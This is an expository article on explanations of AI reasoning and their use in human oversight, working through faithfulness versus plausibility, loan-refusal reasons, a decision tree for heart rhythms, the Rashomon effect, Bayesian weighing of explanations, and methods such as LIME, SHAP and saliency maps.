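# Using Explanations of AI Reasoning for Human Oversight

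## What is an explanation of an AI system, and what is oversight?

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why the system produced a certain output or took a certain action. It can be a sentence, a list of factors with scores, a highlighted patch of an image or a printed rule. Researchers have built systems that supply such accounts since the 1970s, and the field is now called explainable AI. Much of the demand comes from overseers, the people who are responsible for judging what a system does and have some power to correct or stop it. An overseer might be a doctor who acts on the system's diagnosis, a bank officer who lends based on its scores, or an engineer who decides whether to release it. Overseers cannot work out every answer themselves, so they look at the system's reasons. This is sensible only if those are the real reasons for what the system did, which is often hard to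 establish.

### How a trained model reaches an answer

An imaginary bank screens loan applications with a trained model. The model takes in each applicant's income, debts, payment history, years at their current address, and the age of their car. It outputs one number, the estimated chance that the applicant will fail to repay, and the bank refuses everyone whose number is above a cut-off.

A training program, not a person at the bank, produced the rule that links the facts to the number. Engineers gave the program a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and records of old loans that customers had or had not repaid. The program ran the records through the formula, compared the predictions with what had happened, and shifted the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI,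 the formula is made of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple curve, and sends the results to the next layer. After a few layers, each number may blend information about many things, with no single number standing for income or for the car.

The engineers can print every parameter and every intermediate sum for a given applicant. The printout contains the entire basis for the refusal, meaning the information and processing steps that actually led to the output. But it is useless to someone who wants to know whether an old car counts against only those people who have moved recently, because the answer is spread across all the numbers. An explanation has to be much shorter and in terms that people use.

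This gap was much smaller in some older programs. In the 1970s, a Stanford group built MYCIN to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. It was an expert system, a program that follows if-then rules written by hand from specialists' knowledge. Under one rule, if an organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a laboratory staining test), there is strong evidence, 0.8 on the program's scale of certainty, that it is *Neisseria*. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN explained its reasoning. It is a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's (1984) collection of the project's papers, *Rule-Based Expert Systems*. The programmers built every rule from a library of 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so the program could print any rule in English. The program also recorded every goal it pursued, every rule it tried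 and why any rule failed.

When MYCIN asked whether an infection came from the hospital, the doctor could type WHY. The program then printed the rule it was applying, the conditions it had already established and the conclusion that depended on the answer. Typing WHY again moved one goal up the chain of reasoning. HOW moved down the chain to show the grounds for an established fact, which were sometimes just the doctor's own answer to an earlier question, such as question 11. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, another chapter of the book, these commands grew out of a debugging command that displayed the current rule in a programming language. The group later realised that physicians could use the same thing in English.

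Even MYCIN could not explain everything it did. Clancey notes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the program tried the rules for a goal in the order people had happened to enter them. A student who wondered why it asked about alcoholism before steroids might be looking for a medical strategy behind an order that only reflected when the rules were entered.

Some trained models are white-box models, meaning that their own decision rules are also simple enough for people to read. *Interval Coded Scoring* describes a pattern long familiar in medicine, in which each of a few yes-or-no conditions is worth some points and doctors link the total to a level of risk. The bank could score applicants in much the same way. Suppose it sets a pass mark of 60 and an applicant gets 50.

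| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 25 | 27 | 35 |
| Debt relative to income | 12 | 13 | 15 |
| Length of residence | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Age of automobile | 5 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 50 | 61 | 74 |

Anyone can see from the table how the 50 came about, but the main reason for the refusal depends on whom the applicant is compared with. In the United States, a lender must disclose its principal reasons, and *Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, accepts more than one way of picking them. The lender may look for the factors on which she fell furthest below people who only just passed, which puts the car first, at six points short. Or it may compare her with all applicants, which puts payment history first, at ten points short. Both answers are consistent with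 the table. If the bank does not name the comparison it used, she has to guess what she would need to change.

### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes a system's basis for its output, while plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished the two for language-processing systems in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and criticized many researchers for confusing them.

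To write letters explaining its neural network's refusals, the bank adds a second program, trained on letters that loan officers wrote in the past. An applicant receives a letter that cites high debts relative to her income. She finds that reasonable, as would most loan officers. But if the network would have refused her even with no debts, and would have accepted her with a newer car, the letter is plausible but unfaithful. This can happen when both programs work as designed, because the second program learned what refusal letters look like, not how the network reaches its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that training a separate generator on explanations people have supplied favours plausibility and doesn't guarantee faithfulness. The generator's output is one kind of post hoc explanation, an explanation made separately from the process that produced the decision.

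An unfaithful explanation can mislead both the person affected and the person overseeing the system. If a bank's letter wrongly blames a loan refusal on the applicant's debts, she may pay them off, apply again and be refused again. An auditor who reads a thousand such letters may wrongly conclude that the bank is prudent. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing account of the model's reasons. They suggest that if the account is unfaithful, this may be the worst case of all, because the judge believes it and it has legal consequences.

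A bank may accurately give "age of automobile" as its reason for refusing credit and still leave the applicant baffled. The CFPB commentary uses this example to explain that a lender must disclose the actual reason even if its bearing on creditworthiness may not be clear to the applicant. The lender need not describe how or why the factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" even though "too short a period of residence" would help her more. The reasons must also come from the stage that produced the refusal. If she passes the credit-scoring stage and a loan officer then turns her down, the bank must report what the officer reviewed, even if the score included the same factors.

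These are requirements for faithfulness, and they are easier to meet with a points table than with a neural network. In 2022 the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when an algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the commentary's requirement that reasons be accurate does not depend on it.

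We can find out how plausible an explanation is by asking people, but the answer will depend on whom we ask. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats plausibility as how well an explanation fits the user's own understanding of the model, which is subject to that user's knowledge and bias. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as the power to convince people of the model's prediction, whether or not the model was correct.

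Asking people whether an explanation is faithful does not work because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and must rely on indirect measures with differing assumptions. They can observe the model's arithmetic, but it does not come in the form of reasons. Language models also write fluent accounts of their own answers on request, which makes it easier to mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that the way developers train these models favours convincing explanations over accurate ones.

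Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation shorter than the process it describes leaves something out, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of similar inputs. "Age of automobile" may describe the network's refusals well for people with short payment histories and badly for everyone else. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that when builders claim a model is readable by design, someone has to check the claim. The bank's points table, for example, is a white box only if the bank actually uses it to decide.

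### Understanding and the power to act

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene where the risks call for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. This definition combines two things that can exist separately. One is intellectual oversight, which means understanding a system's reasons and judging whether they are good. The other is the power to intervene by overriding an output, halting the system, escalating a case or having the model retrained.

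Suppose a branch officer at the bank correctly understands that the network marks people down for old cars. She thinks this is silly, but she can't override the decision, so her understanding doesn't help the applicant unless it reaches someone who can. Another officer can override any refusal but sees only the word "refused". He may go by sympathy or let every refusal stand, and if he does override one, he may turn a sound refusal into a bad loan. Gaube and colleagues make the capacity to intervene depend on both understanding and control, and they warn of an illusion of human control where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems, but a company that seats someone in front of a screen to comply may create only the illusion of control.

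Overseers also need to understand the cause of a decision to choose the right intervention. If the refusal came from a typing error in the car's year, the bank can correct the record and run the application again. If the network penalises all old cars, correcting one file doesn't help the other applicants, and the bank has to retrain the model or stop using it. G. Anthony Gorry, a medical computing researcher whose 1973 essay influenced the MYCIN group, linked explanation to correction early. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* quotes him asking that a program identify its facts and its steps of deduction so that an expert could correct them.

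An explanation is only one source of information an overseer can use. Gaube and colleagues also list logs, alerts and estimates of uncertainty, and add that people must notice the relevant signal and interpret it correctly, with enough time to act.

### Who oversees, and what they want to know

Developers can rebuild the model, so they want to know how it behaves over many cases and where it will fail on new ones. They treat a single refusal as a sign of a wider problem. An auditor or compliance officer asks whether the system meets the law and the company's obligations, for instance whether it uses the address as a proxy for a factor that the law forbids, and may be able to force a change. A professional user, such as the loan officer or a radiologist, must decide right away whether to accept a particular output. Gaube and colleagues call these levels of oversight systemic, compliance and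 real-time, respectively. They stress that the terms refer to roles, so a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool can also override it and report its faults.

The affected person, here the applicant, is an overseer only in a weak sense. She can dispute her own case, correct her data or complain. She wants to know why she was turned down and what she can do about it. The CFPB commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her, but a developer could do very little with only those four.

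Other parties want explanations for different purposes. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* gives five motives for having an expert system explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. It reasonably ties persuasion to responsibility, because physicians are morally and legally responsible for acting on a program's advice and so must understand it. But a bank that mainly wants fewer complaints can get acceptance with a plausible letter, whether or not the letter is faithful to the system's reasoning, while debugging requires a faithful explanation.

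### Claims about the system and claims about the world

MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The program could print the rule, and the printout accurately stated what the program followed. Clancey observes that the rule leaves out the medical reason for it, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens permanent teeth. MYCIN would have applied the rule the same way if that reason had been false. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what all the words meant but had no idea why the rule was correct. He had also found that many physicians who believed and followed such rules could not explain why the rules were correct.

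"The program withholds tetracycline from young children" is a claim about the system, while "tetracycline harms young children" is a claim about the world. At the bank, the corresponding claims are "the model counts an old car against the applicant" and "people with old cars repay less often". An engineer can check the first without repayment records by submitting the same application with a newer car and seeing whether the model's output changes. To check the second, she needs the repayment records instead of the model. Either claim can be true without the other. The model may have learned a quirk of one branch's old files, or old cars may really be associated with missed payments while the model doesn't use them.

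People confuse what the model relies on with what predicts default, in both directions. An overseer who correctly learns that the model relies on the car's age may come to believe that old cars predict default, though she has learned only what the model does. Someone who already believes that old cars predict default will find a letter citing the car plausible, and may mistake that plausibility for faithfulness, taking it as a sign that the model relied on the car's age.

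Overseers use explanations in three ways, each of which can involve either kind of claim. They can confirm what they already believed, as when a loan officer who expects payment history to count most checks whether the explanation matches. They can challenge the system's inference, as when she disputes a refusal because she sees that the car's age counted against a customer who inherited an old car and has never missed a payment. Or they can form a new hypothesis, as when the explanation gives weight to something nobody at the bank had considered, such as a recent change of address, and she checks the repayment records to see whether it matters.

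## What does it take to confirm, challenge or generate an assumption?

*Demonstration of the potential of white-box machine learning approaches to gain insights* (Rieg, Frick and colleagues, 2020) sets out these three uses in a study of heart rhythms and links them to verification, falsification and exploration in science. The researchers trained a decision tree on electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and compared the tree with the cardiology literature. If the tree relies on a relationship that cardiologists already know, the researchers count the relationship as verified. If it leaves out a feature that cardiologists consider important, the researchers treat that as a challenge to existing knowledge. If it combines features in a way nobody has described, they have something new to explore.

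A decision tree is a white-box model, so its printed rules are the rules it applies. Rieg and colleagues therefore knew what their system relied on, but it is much less certain what they could learn from it about hearts.

### One patient's path through the tree

The data are ten-second recordings from 10,646 patients at Shaoxing People's Hospital in China. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), who published them in *A 12-lead electrocardiogram database for arrhythmia research covering more than 10,000 patients*, report that one licensed physician labelled each patient's rhythm, a second checked the label, and a senior physician settled disagreements. Rieg and colleagues merged the eleven rhythms into four groups:

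- atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter, in which the heart's upper chambers fire rapidly and often irregularly
- tachycardias, or fast rhythms
- sinus bradycardia, a slow rhythm
- normal rhythm, which here includes mostly harmless irregularities that are common in young people

The program that built the tree, C5.0, calculated how much information a split on each feature would give about a patient's group. It put the most informative feature at the top, repeated the calculation within each branch, and pruned the splits that added little. To keep the tree readable, Rieg and colleagues allowed a split only where it covered at least 40 cases. They report supplying 24 features, though their table lists 23, and the finished tree uses five. These are the ventricular and atrial rates (how many times a minute the heart's lower and upper chambers beat), the RR-interval variation (the standard deviation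 of the gaps between beats as a percentage of the average gap), the difference between the longest and shortest gap, and the patient's age.

Suppose a woman of 70 has a ventricular rate of 88, an atrial rate of 90 and an RR-interval variation of 22%. Her ventricular rate is above 59 and below 100, so she falls into neither the tree's branch for slow rhythms nor its branch for fast ones. A variation below 15.168 would put her in the normal group immediately, but hers is higher, so the next test is her age. She is over 35 and both her rates are above 74, so the tree assigns her to atrial fibrillation or flutter. A woman of 30 with the same recording would be placed in the normal group. Anyone can verify this by hand, and it is beyond dispute as a claim about the system.

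The tree classified 1,982 of 2,116 test patients correctly. Its balanced accuracy, which averages how well it finds each rhythm and how well it rules each one out, was 95.35%. A random forest, which combines the votes of many trees and is practically impossible to read, reached 96.00% with the same features.

Making the model readable lowered its average score by less than one percentage point, but the tree was weaker at detecting atrial fibrillation or flutter. It missed 71 of the 440 patients with these conditions and put 23 of those 71 in the normal group. An F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, of about 0.85 for these patients can be calculated from its results. A much larger model that Zheng and colleagues had trained with 230 features scored 0.94.

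### Verified, not verified, new

Rieg and colleagues give seven verdicts on what the tree did to existing knowledge.

| Feature or combination | Rhythm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial rate differs from ventricular rate | Atrial fibrillation or flutter | Verified |
| RR-interval variation | Atrial fibrillation or flutter | Verified |
| Both rates below 60 | Sinus bradycardia | Verified |
| "HRV Mean" | Sinus bradycardia | Not verified |
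| RMSSD, a measure of beat-to-beat change | Atrial fibrillation or flutter | Not verified |
| Ventricular rate, RR-interval variation and age | Atrial fibrillation or flutter against normal rhythm | New knowledge |
| Ventricular rate and RR-interval variation | Atrial fibrillation or flutter against tachycardia | New knowledge |

The tree's bradycardia rule has a balanced accuracy of 99.07%, but it doesn't verify anything about bradycardia itself. Cardiologists define sinus bradycardia as a heart rate below 60, and the physicians who labelled the recordings presumably applied that definition. A tree trained on their labels was bound to split near 60 unless the data were badly wrong. The split at 59 is useful to an engineer because it shows that the training worked.

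Physicians also recognise atrial fibrillation partly by irregular beats, so the labels already contained some of what the tree "verified" about RR-interval variation. But nobody supplied the threshold of 15.168, and Rieg and colleagues found outside support for it. In an earlier study by van den Berg and colleagues, healthy subjects fell below that value and patients with atrial fibrillation above it. This is some evidence for the threshold because the comparison could have contradicted it.

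The rule about differing rates is harder to judge. The atrial rate depends on the time between P-waves, the small waves that the heart's upper chambers produce, but in atrial fibrillation a wavering baseline replaces them. Zheng and colleagues exported the rates from the General Electric system that stored the recordings, so this part of the tree may reflect how the machine's software handles missing P-waves as much as what the heart does.

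The "not verified" entries are weaker still. Rieg and colleagues note that bradycardia can also be detected from heart rate variability, and conclude that the two rates must be more descriptive because the tree does not use "HRV Mean" for it. Yet their own list of features defines HRV Mean as the average gap between beats, which is the heart rate in another form rather than a measure of variability. *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* (Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues, 2021) gives the rate as 60,000 divided by the gap in milliseconds. A rate of 59 therefore corresponds to a gap of about 1,017 milliseconds, and a split at either number divides the patients in the same way, apart from small differences in measurement, so the tree gains nothing from using both.

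RMSSD and RR-interval variation both describe irregular beating, though they aren't exact duplicates. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) uses data on 155 hepatitis patients to show how such overlap can mislead. An earlier analysis had identified four variables as important for survival. When Diaconis and Efron repeated the selection on 500 random resamples of the patients, none of the four was selected in more than 60% of the resamples, and they concluded that nobody should take the four too seriously. Breiman found that one of them, variable 12, was a stand-in for variable 17. Either variable alone gave an error rate of 14.3%, and using both did no better. Once one was in a model, the other was left out, so neither could appear consistently, although together they carried nearly all the predictive information. To challenge the importance of RMSSD, one would have to retrain the tree without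 RR-interval variation and see whether RMSSD took its place without a loss of accuracy.

The new knowledge, the age split at 35, has a fairly plain explanation in the data. According to Zheng and colleagues, the patients with sinus irregularity were 34.75 years old on average, and those with atrial fibrillation 73.36. Rieg and colleagues had put the young, mostly healthy people with irregular heartbeats into the normal group, so age was a convenient way to separate them from old people who also had irregular heartbeats. They also point out that heartbeats are known to vary less as people get older. The rule is sensible, but data from a hospital with fewer young patients might give a different cut-off or none.

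For patients whose ventricular rate is over 100, the tree assigns tachycardia if the RR-interval variation is below 12.601. Above that, it assigns atrial fibrillation or flutter, unless the rate exceeds 194, in which case it assigns tachycardia. Perhaps no physician had written this rule down before, and it may be useful. But the test patients were a random fifth of the same dataset, so they shared a hospital, a recording system and a labelling procedure with the training patients. Rieg and colleagues say in their discussion that such combinations allow new hypotheses, which describes the result better than the "new knowledge" in their table. Hicks and colleagues, by contrast, checked their electrocardiogram models on a second population.

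The thresholds came from the algorithm, but people chose the features, merged the rhythms and set the 40-case minimum. Rieg and colleagues nonetheless describe the algorithm as a neutral tool that decides without bias. They also tested its robustness by leaving out patients under 18 and, separately, two rare tachycardias. Balanced accuracy stayed at 95.2% and 94.99% respectively. This is reassuring about the predictions, but a tree's rules can change while its accuracy stays the same.

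### Many models fit the same data

A dataset often allows many different models with about the same error. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses agree on the facts of a violent incident but tell very different stories about it. For example, an analyst who wants the best equation using five of 30 variables has about 140,000 possible sets to choose from. Usually, many of these sets give equations with an error within 1% of the lowest, but which variables appear important differs from one equation to another. In his experiments with decision trees, Breiman could remove a random 2–3% of the training data and get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting values and found 32 distinct solutions that performed about equally well.

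One cause is overlap between features, as with variables 12 and 17, and another is noise. Accuracy on a few thousand patients is a single, imprecise number, so it cannot distinguish models that disagree on only a handful of cases or reach the same answers in different ways. The way programs grow trees adds to the problem because, when two features are nearly tied for the top position, adding or removing a few patients can change which one is chosen, and every split below depends on that choice.

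*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to list every good tree for a dataset. The method scores each tree by its error rate plus a small penalty for every endpoint, and keeps all the trees whose score is within a chosen margin of the best. On a dataset about criminal reoffending, a margin of 15% left about a trillion trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes a newer method that produces them from best to worst. Nobody has published such a list for the heart-rhythm tree, but Rieg and colleagues' own comparison also suggests that different models can perform about equally well. Logistic regression, a weighted sum of the features, reached 94.51%, within a percentage point of the tree, without using the tree's threshold of 15.168 or any other threshold on the features.

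Breiman warned that conclusions from a fitted model "are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". For example, *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2025) fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, varying how strongly the training discouraged large weights. Average accuracy differed by only 0.21 percentage points between the two ends of that scale, but the gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important in 73 of 100 runs at one end and in none at the other. For CCK, the figures were 2 and 87. Two biologists looking at models from opposite ends would report different lists of cancer genes, and each list would describe its model correctly.

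The same can happen when models agree on a particular case. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 neural networks that differed only in random details of training, such as the starting values of their parameters. They found that two networks could give the same answer for the same input but associate it with different features. Their evidence comes from post hoc importance scores, so they do not claim to have shown that the internal mechanisms differ. Still, agreement from a second network doesn't show that the first one's reasons were good.

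*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the set of good models. This may be enough for an auditor. If the bank refuses people using a model that counts the age of their car, it makes no difference to them that another model would not have. But the finding holds only until the bank retrains the model. For someone who wants to know whether old cars predict missed payments, one model's reliance on them is weak evidence.

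A better approach is to measure how important a feature is across all the good models. Xin and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest importance of each feature over every near-optimal tree. In a survey about coupons for bars, how often people went to bars was the most important feature in every good tree, which is a much stronger result than finding it in one. In the reoffending data, features related to prior offences were very important to some good trees, but not necessarily to all. Common importance scores do not provide this range because, as *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) points out, they estimate a feature's importance only for the model they are applied to. The paper also discusses unobserved confounding, where something that nobody recorded influences both a feature and the outcome. Comparing more models built from the same records does not remove that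 problem.

Averaging explanations can hide disagreement between them. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers. Each fitted models over a conventional range of settings, averaged the importance scores and reported the top 50 genes. HMGCS2 appeared in none of their reports.

Breiman thought we could learn about the world from models, and more reliably from more accurate ones. Rieg and colleagues likewise wanted an accurate tree so that its rules would be valid. Accuracy is surely necessary, but it isn't enough to choose among a trillion accurate trees. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, sees an advantage in having so many, because some are likely to be simple enough to read. She cites Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac. He found that all his models with 27 to 36 applicant characteristics performed equally well on test data,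 and that a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. A bank in that position could use the scorecard without losing accuracy, but it could not conclude that the characteristics missing from the scorecard have no bearing on repayment.

### How far an explanation should move an overseer

If a system is a small decision tree, an overseer can read it to see what it relies on. A post hoc explanation may be wrong, so she has to treat it as evidence. She can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, to work out how much the explanation should change her mind.

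Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the bank's loan model uses the applicant's postcode. All the numbers here are invented. Before she sees any explanation, she puts the probability at 0.5. She has a good explanation method, which names postcode in 80% of cases when the model uses it and in 10% when the model does not. If U means that the model uses postcode and N that the explanation names it, then

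P(U | N) = P(N | U) × P(U) / [P(N | U) × P(U) + P(N | not U) × P(not U)]

Suppose there are 200 models, 100 of which use postcode, and each has one explanation. The explanations mention postcode for 80 of the models that use it and 10 of those that don't. So when an explanation mentions postcode, the probability that the model uses it is 80 out of 90, or about 0.89. The explanations omit postcode for 20 models that use it and 90 that don't, so when an explanation doesn't mention postcode, the probability that the model uses it is 20 out of 110, or about 0.18.

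She might instead have a poorer method, which names postcode in only 30% of the cases where the model uses it and still in 10% of the cases where the model does not.

| Method | Before the explanation | After it names postcode | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names postcode in 80% of cases when used | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| Names postcode in 30% of cases when used | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.44 |

If the poorer method's explanation omits postcode, the auditor's estimate barely changes, because the method usually omits postcode whether or not the model uses it. If the explanation names postcode, the probability that the model uses it still rises to 0.75, because the method names postcode three times as often when the model uses it as when it doesn't. An auditor with this method could find good grounds to investigate the bank, but she could not clear it. Reading a hundred explanations instead of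 one may not help her clear it either, if the method misses postcode for the same reason every time.

False alarms matter just as much. If the poorer method also named postcode in 30% of cases when the model did not use it, an explanation that named it would leave her estimate at 0.5. An explanation confirms a belief only to the extent that it would probably have been different if the belief were false. This makes plausible explanations unreliable for confirmation. The bank's letter-writing program might cite debts in nine letters out of ten, whatever the model did. If a loan officer expects debts to matter, nearly every letter will seem to confirm her view, but none of them should change it.

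The rule also applies to claims about the world, and it explains the problem with the heart-rhythm verdicts. If the labels follow a heart-rate cut-off of 60, a tree will split near 60 whatever else is true of slow hearts. If the tree can use RR-interval variation, it may well not use RMSSD, even if RMSSD is informative. In both cases, the evidence was likely whether or not the assumption was true.

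New hypotheses usually start from a much lower probability than 0.5 because nobody had thought them likely. Suppose the auditor had given only a 0.05 probability that the model uses postcode. If the good method then produced an explanation that named postcode, that probability would rise to about 0.30. This is well worth a follow-up, such as submitting the same application with a different postcode, but the model still probably doesn't use it. Even if the auditor were certain that it did, they still wouldn't know whether people in some postcodes repay less often.

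To use explanations to confirm, challenge or generate an assumption, an overseer needs to know how often the explanation method names a factor when the model uses it, and how often it names the factor when the model doesn't. Someone has to measure those rates by testing the method on models whose use of the factor is already known, because the overseer can't learn them from the explanations alone.

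## How are explanations made, and which are post hoc?

Explanation methods can miss factors that a model uses or name factors that it doesn't use. How often they make these errors depends on how they work. Some methods only run the model on altered inputs, while others need access to its internal values.

### Reading the rule

A person can explain a white-box model's decision by applying its rule to the case by hand, as with the bank's points table or the heart-rhythm tree. This shows every step from input to output, but not why the rule has that form. For example, the table gives 5 points for an old car but doesn't include which past loans led to that number.

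The rule also has to be short. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, often favours models with few parts, because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once and a small model lets them see how its variables work together. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that it is unreasonable to expect anyone to follow even a weighted sum, despite its simple form, when hundreds of features matter.

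### A local substitute for the model

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a small, readable model to a large model's behaviour around a single input. LIME requires that input and the ability to run the large model, but not access to its parameters.

1. The program divides the input into parts that people recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
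2. It makes many altered copies, often thousands, by deleting random words or greying out random patches, and runs the large model on each copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the further the copy is from the original.
4. It selects a few of the parts and gives each a score, so that the sum of the scores comes as close as possible to the large model's outputs.

If f is the large model, g the small one and π(z) the weight of copy z, the last step looks for the g that minimises

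Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

LIME shows the user a short list of features that count for or against a prediction. In one illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as counting for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it.

LIME leaves out how the model behaves far from this patient. Because g is a sum, it also leaves out any effect that two symptoms have only together. Nor can it represent a reason that doesn't correspond to any of the parts. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of a patch can't explain the label.

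Someone also has to choose how fast the weights shrink with distance. Suppose a model's estimate of default risk falls steeply as income rises from £20,000 to £30,000 and stays flat above that. For an applicant on £32,000, LIME would report that income doesn't matter if the weights shrink quickly, and that it matters a lot if they shrink slowly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, found that local models can disagree widely in this way even with only one variable.

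### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides what a team earns among its members. In their method, SHAP, the features are the team, and the amount to divide is the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. Let F be the set of all features, and let v(S) be the output the model would be expected to give if only the features in S were known. The score of feature i is

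φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what i adds once the features in S are known. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly those features come before i. The score is therefore the average amount that i adds, over every order in which one could reveal the features.

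Suppose a model has two features, A and B. Its output is 0.2 with neither known, 0.5 with A alone, 0.4 with B alone and 0.9 with both. The features can be added in only two orders, A then B or B then A.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The scores add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9, but they don't show that A and B interact. Alone, A adds 0.3 and B adds 0.2. The other 0.2 appears only when both are present. *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that the Shapley value divides such a surplus equally among the features involved, so A and B each get 0.1 of it. Other models could have produced the same scores, or equally misleading ones.

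| Model | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features interact | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Features simply add | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Either is enough | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A settles it | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The first two models get identical scores, yet removing A lowers the output by 0.5 in one and 0.4 in the other. In the third, each feature gets half the credit, although removing either one alone changes nothing. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that individual scores cannot show such synergy or redundancy, and describes extensions that score groups of features separately. In the last model, B has a score of 0.15 even though it makes no difference once A is known. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models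 in which SHAP likewise gives weight to features irrelevant to the prediction. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes this to the usual choice of v, not to Shapley's formula, and proposes a different v based on logic.

The choice of v matters because it determines how the program fills in missing features, which most models can't run without. The program can use values from the whole dataset, regardless of the known features, or only values that occur alongside the known features. Suppose a loan model uses only income. It predicts a risk of 0.5 for people on low incomes and 0.1 for people on high incomes, and the two groups are the same size. Everyone on a low income lives in the same postcode, and nobody else does. A low-income applicant's risk is 0.2 above the average of 0.3, and the explanation has to divide that 0.2 between the features. With the first method, income gets all of it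 and postcode gets nothing. With the second, each gets 0.1, because knowing the postcode is enough to predict the model's output.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the application. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses postcode needs the first version, which is true to the model. The second is true to the data because it reflects how features go together among real applicants, but it still explains the model's outputs, not who repays. The first also has a drawback, which is that it can run the model on combinations that never occur, such as a low income in the wealthy postcode. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that researchers have recommended opposite choices for this reason. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way, but then simplify the calculation by assuming features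 are independent, which turns it into the first. An auditor who sees a SHAP score for postcode therefore has to ask which version the bank ran.

With 30 features there are more than a billion sets S, so programs usually estimate the scores from a sample of them. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, uses the same kind of weighted fit as LIME, with weights chosen so that the fit produces Shapley values.

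### Saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculated how much a slight change to each pixel would change an image classifier's score for a class. This quantity is the gradient, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. They discarded the sign, kept the largest value across the colour channels, and displayed the result as a saliency map, a picture in which the brightest pixels have the most influence on the score.

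Without the sign, the map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. It also shows only the effect of tiny changes. If the score for "dog" has levelled off near its maximum, the gradient may be close to zero across the dog, even though erasing the dog would change the answer.

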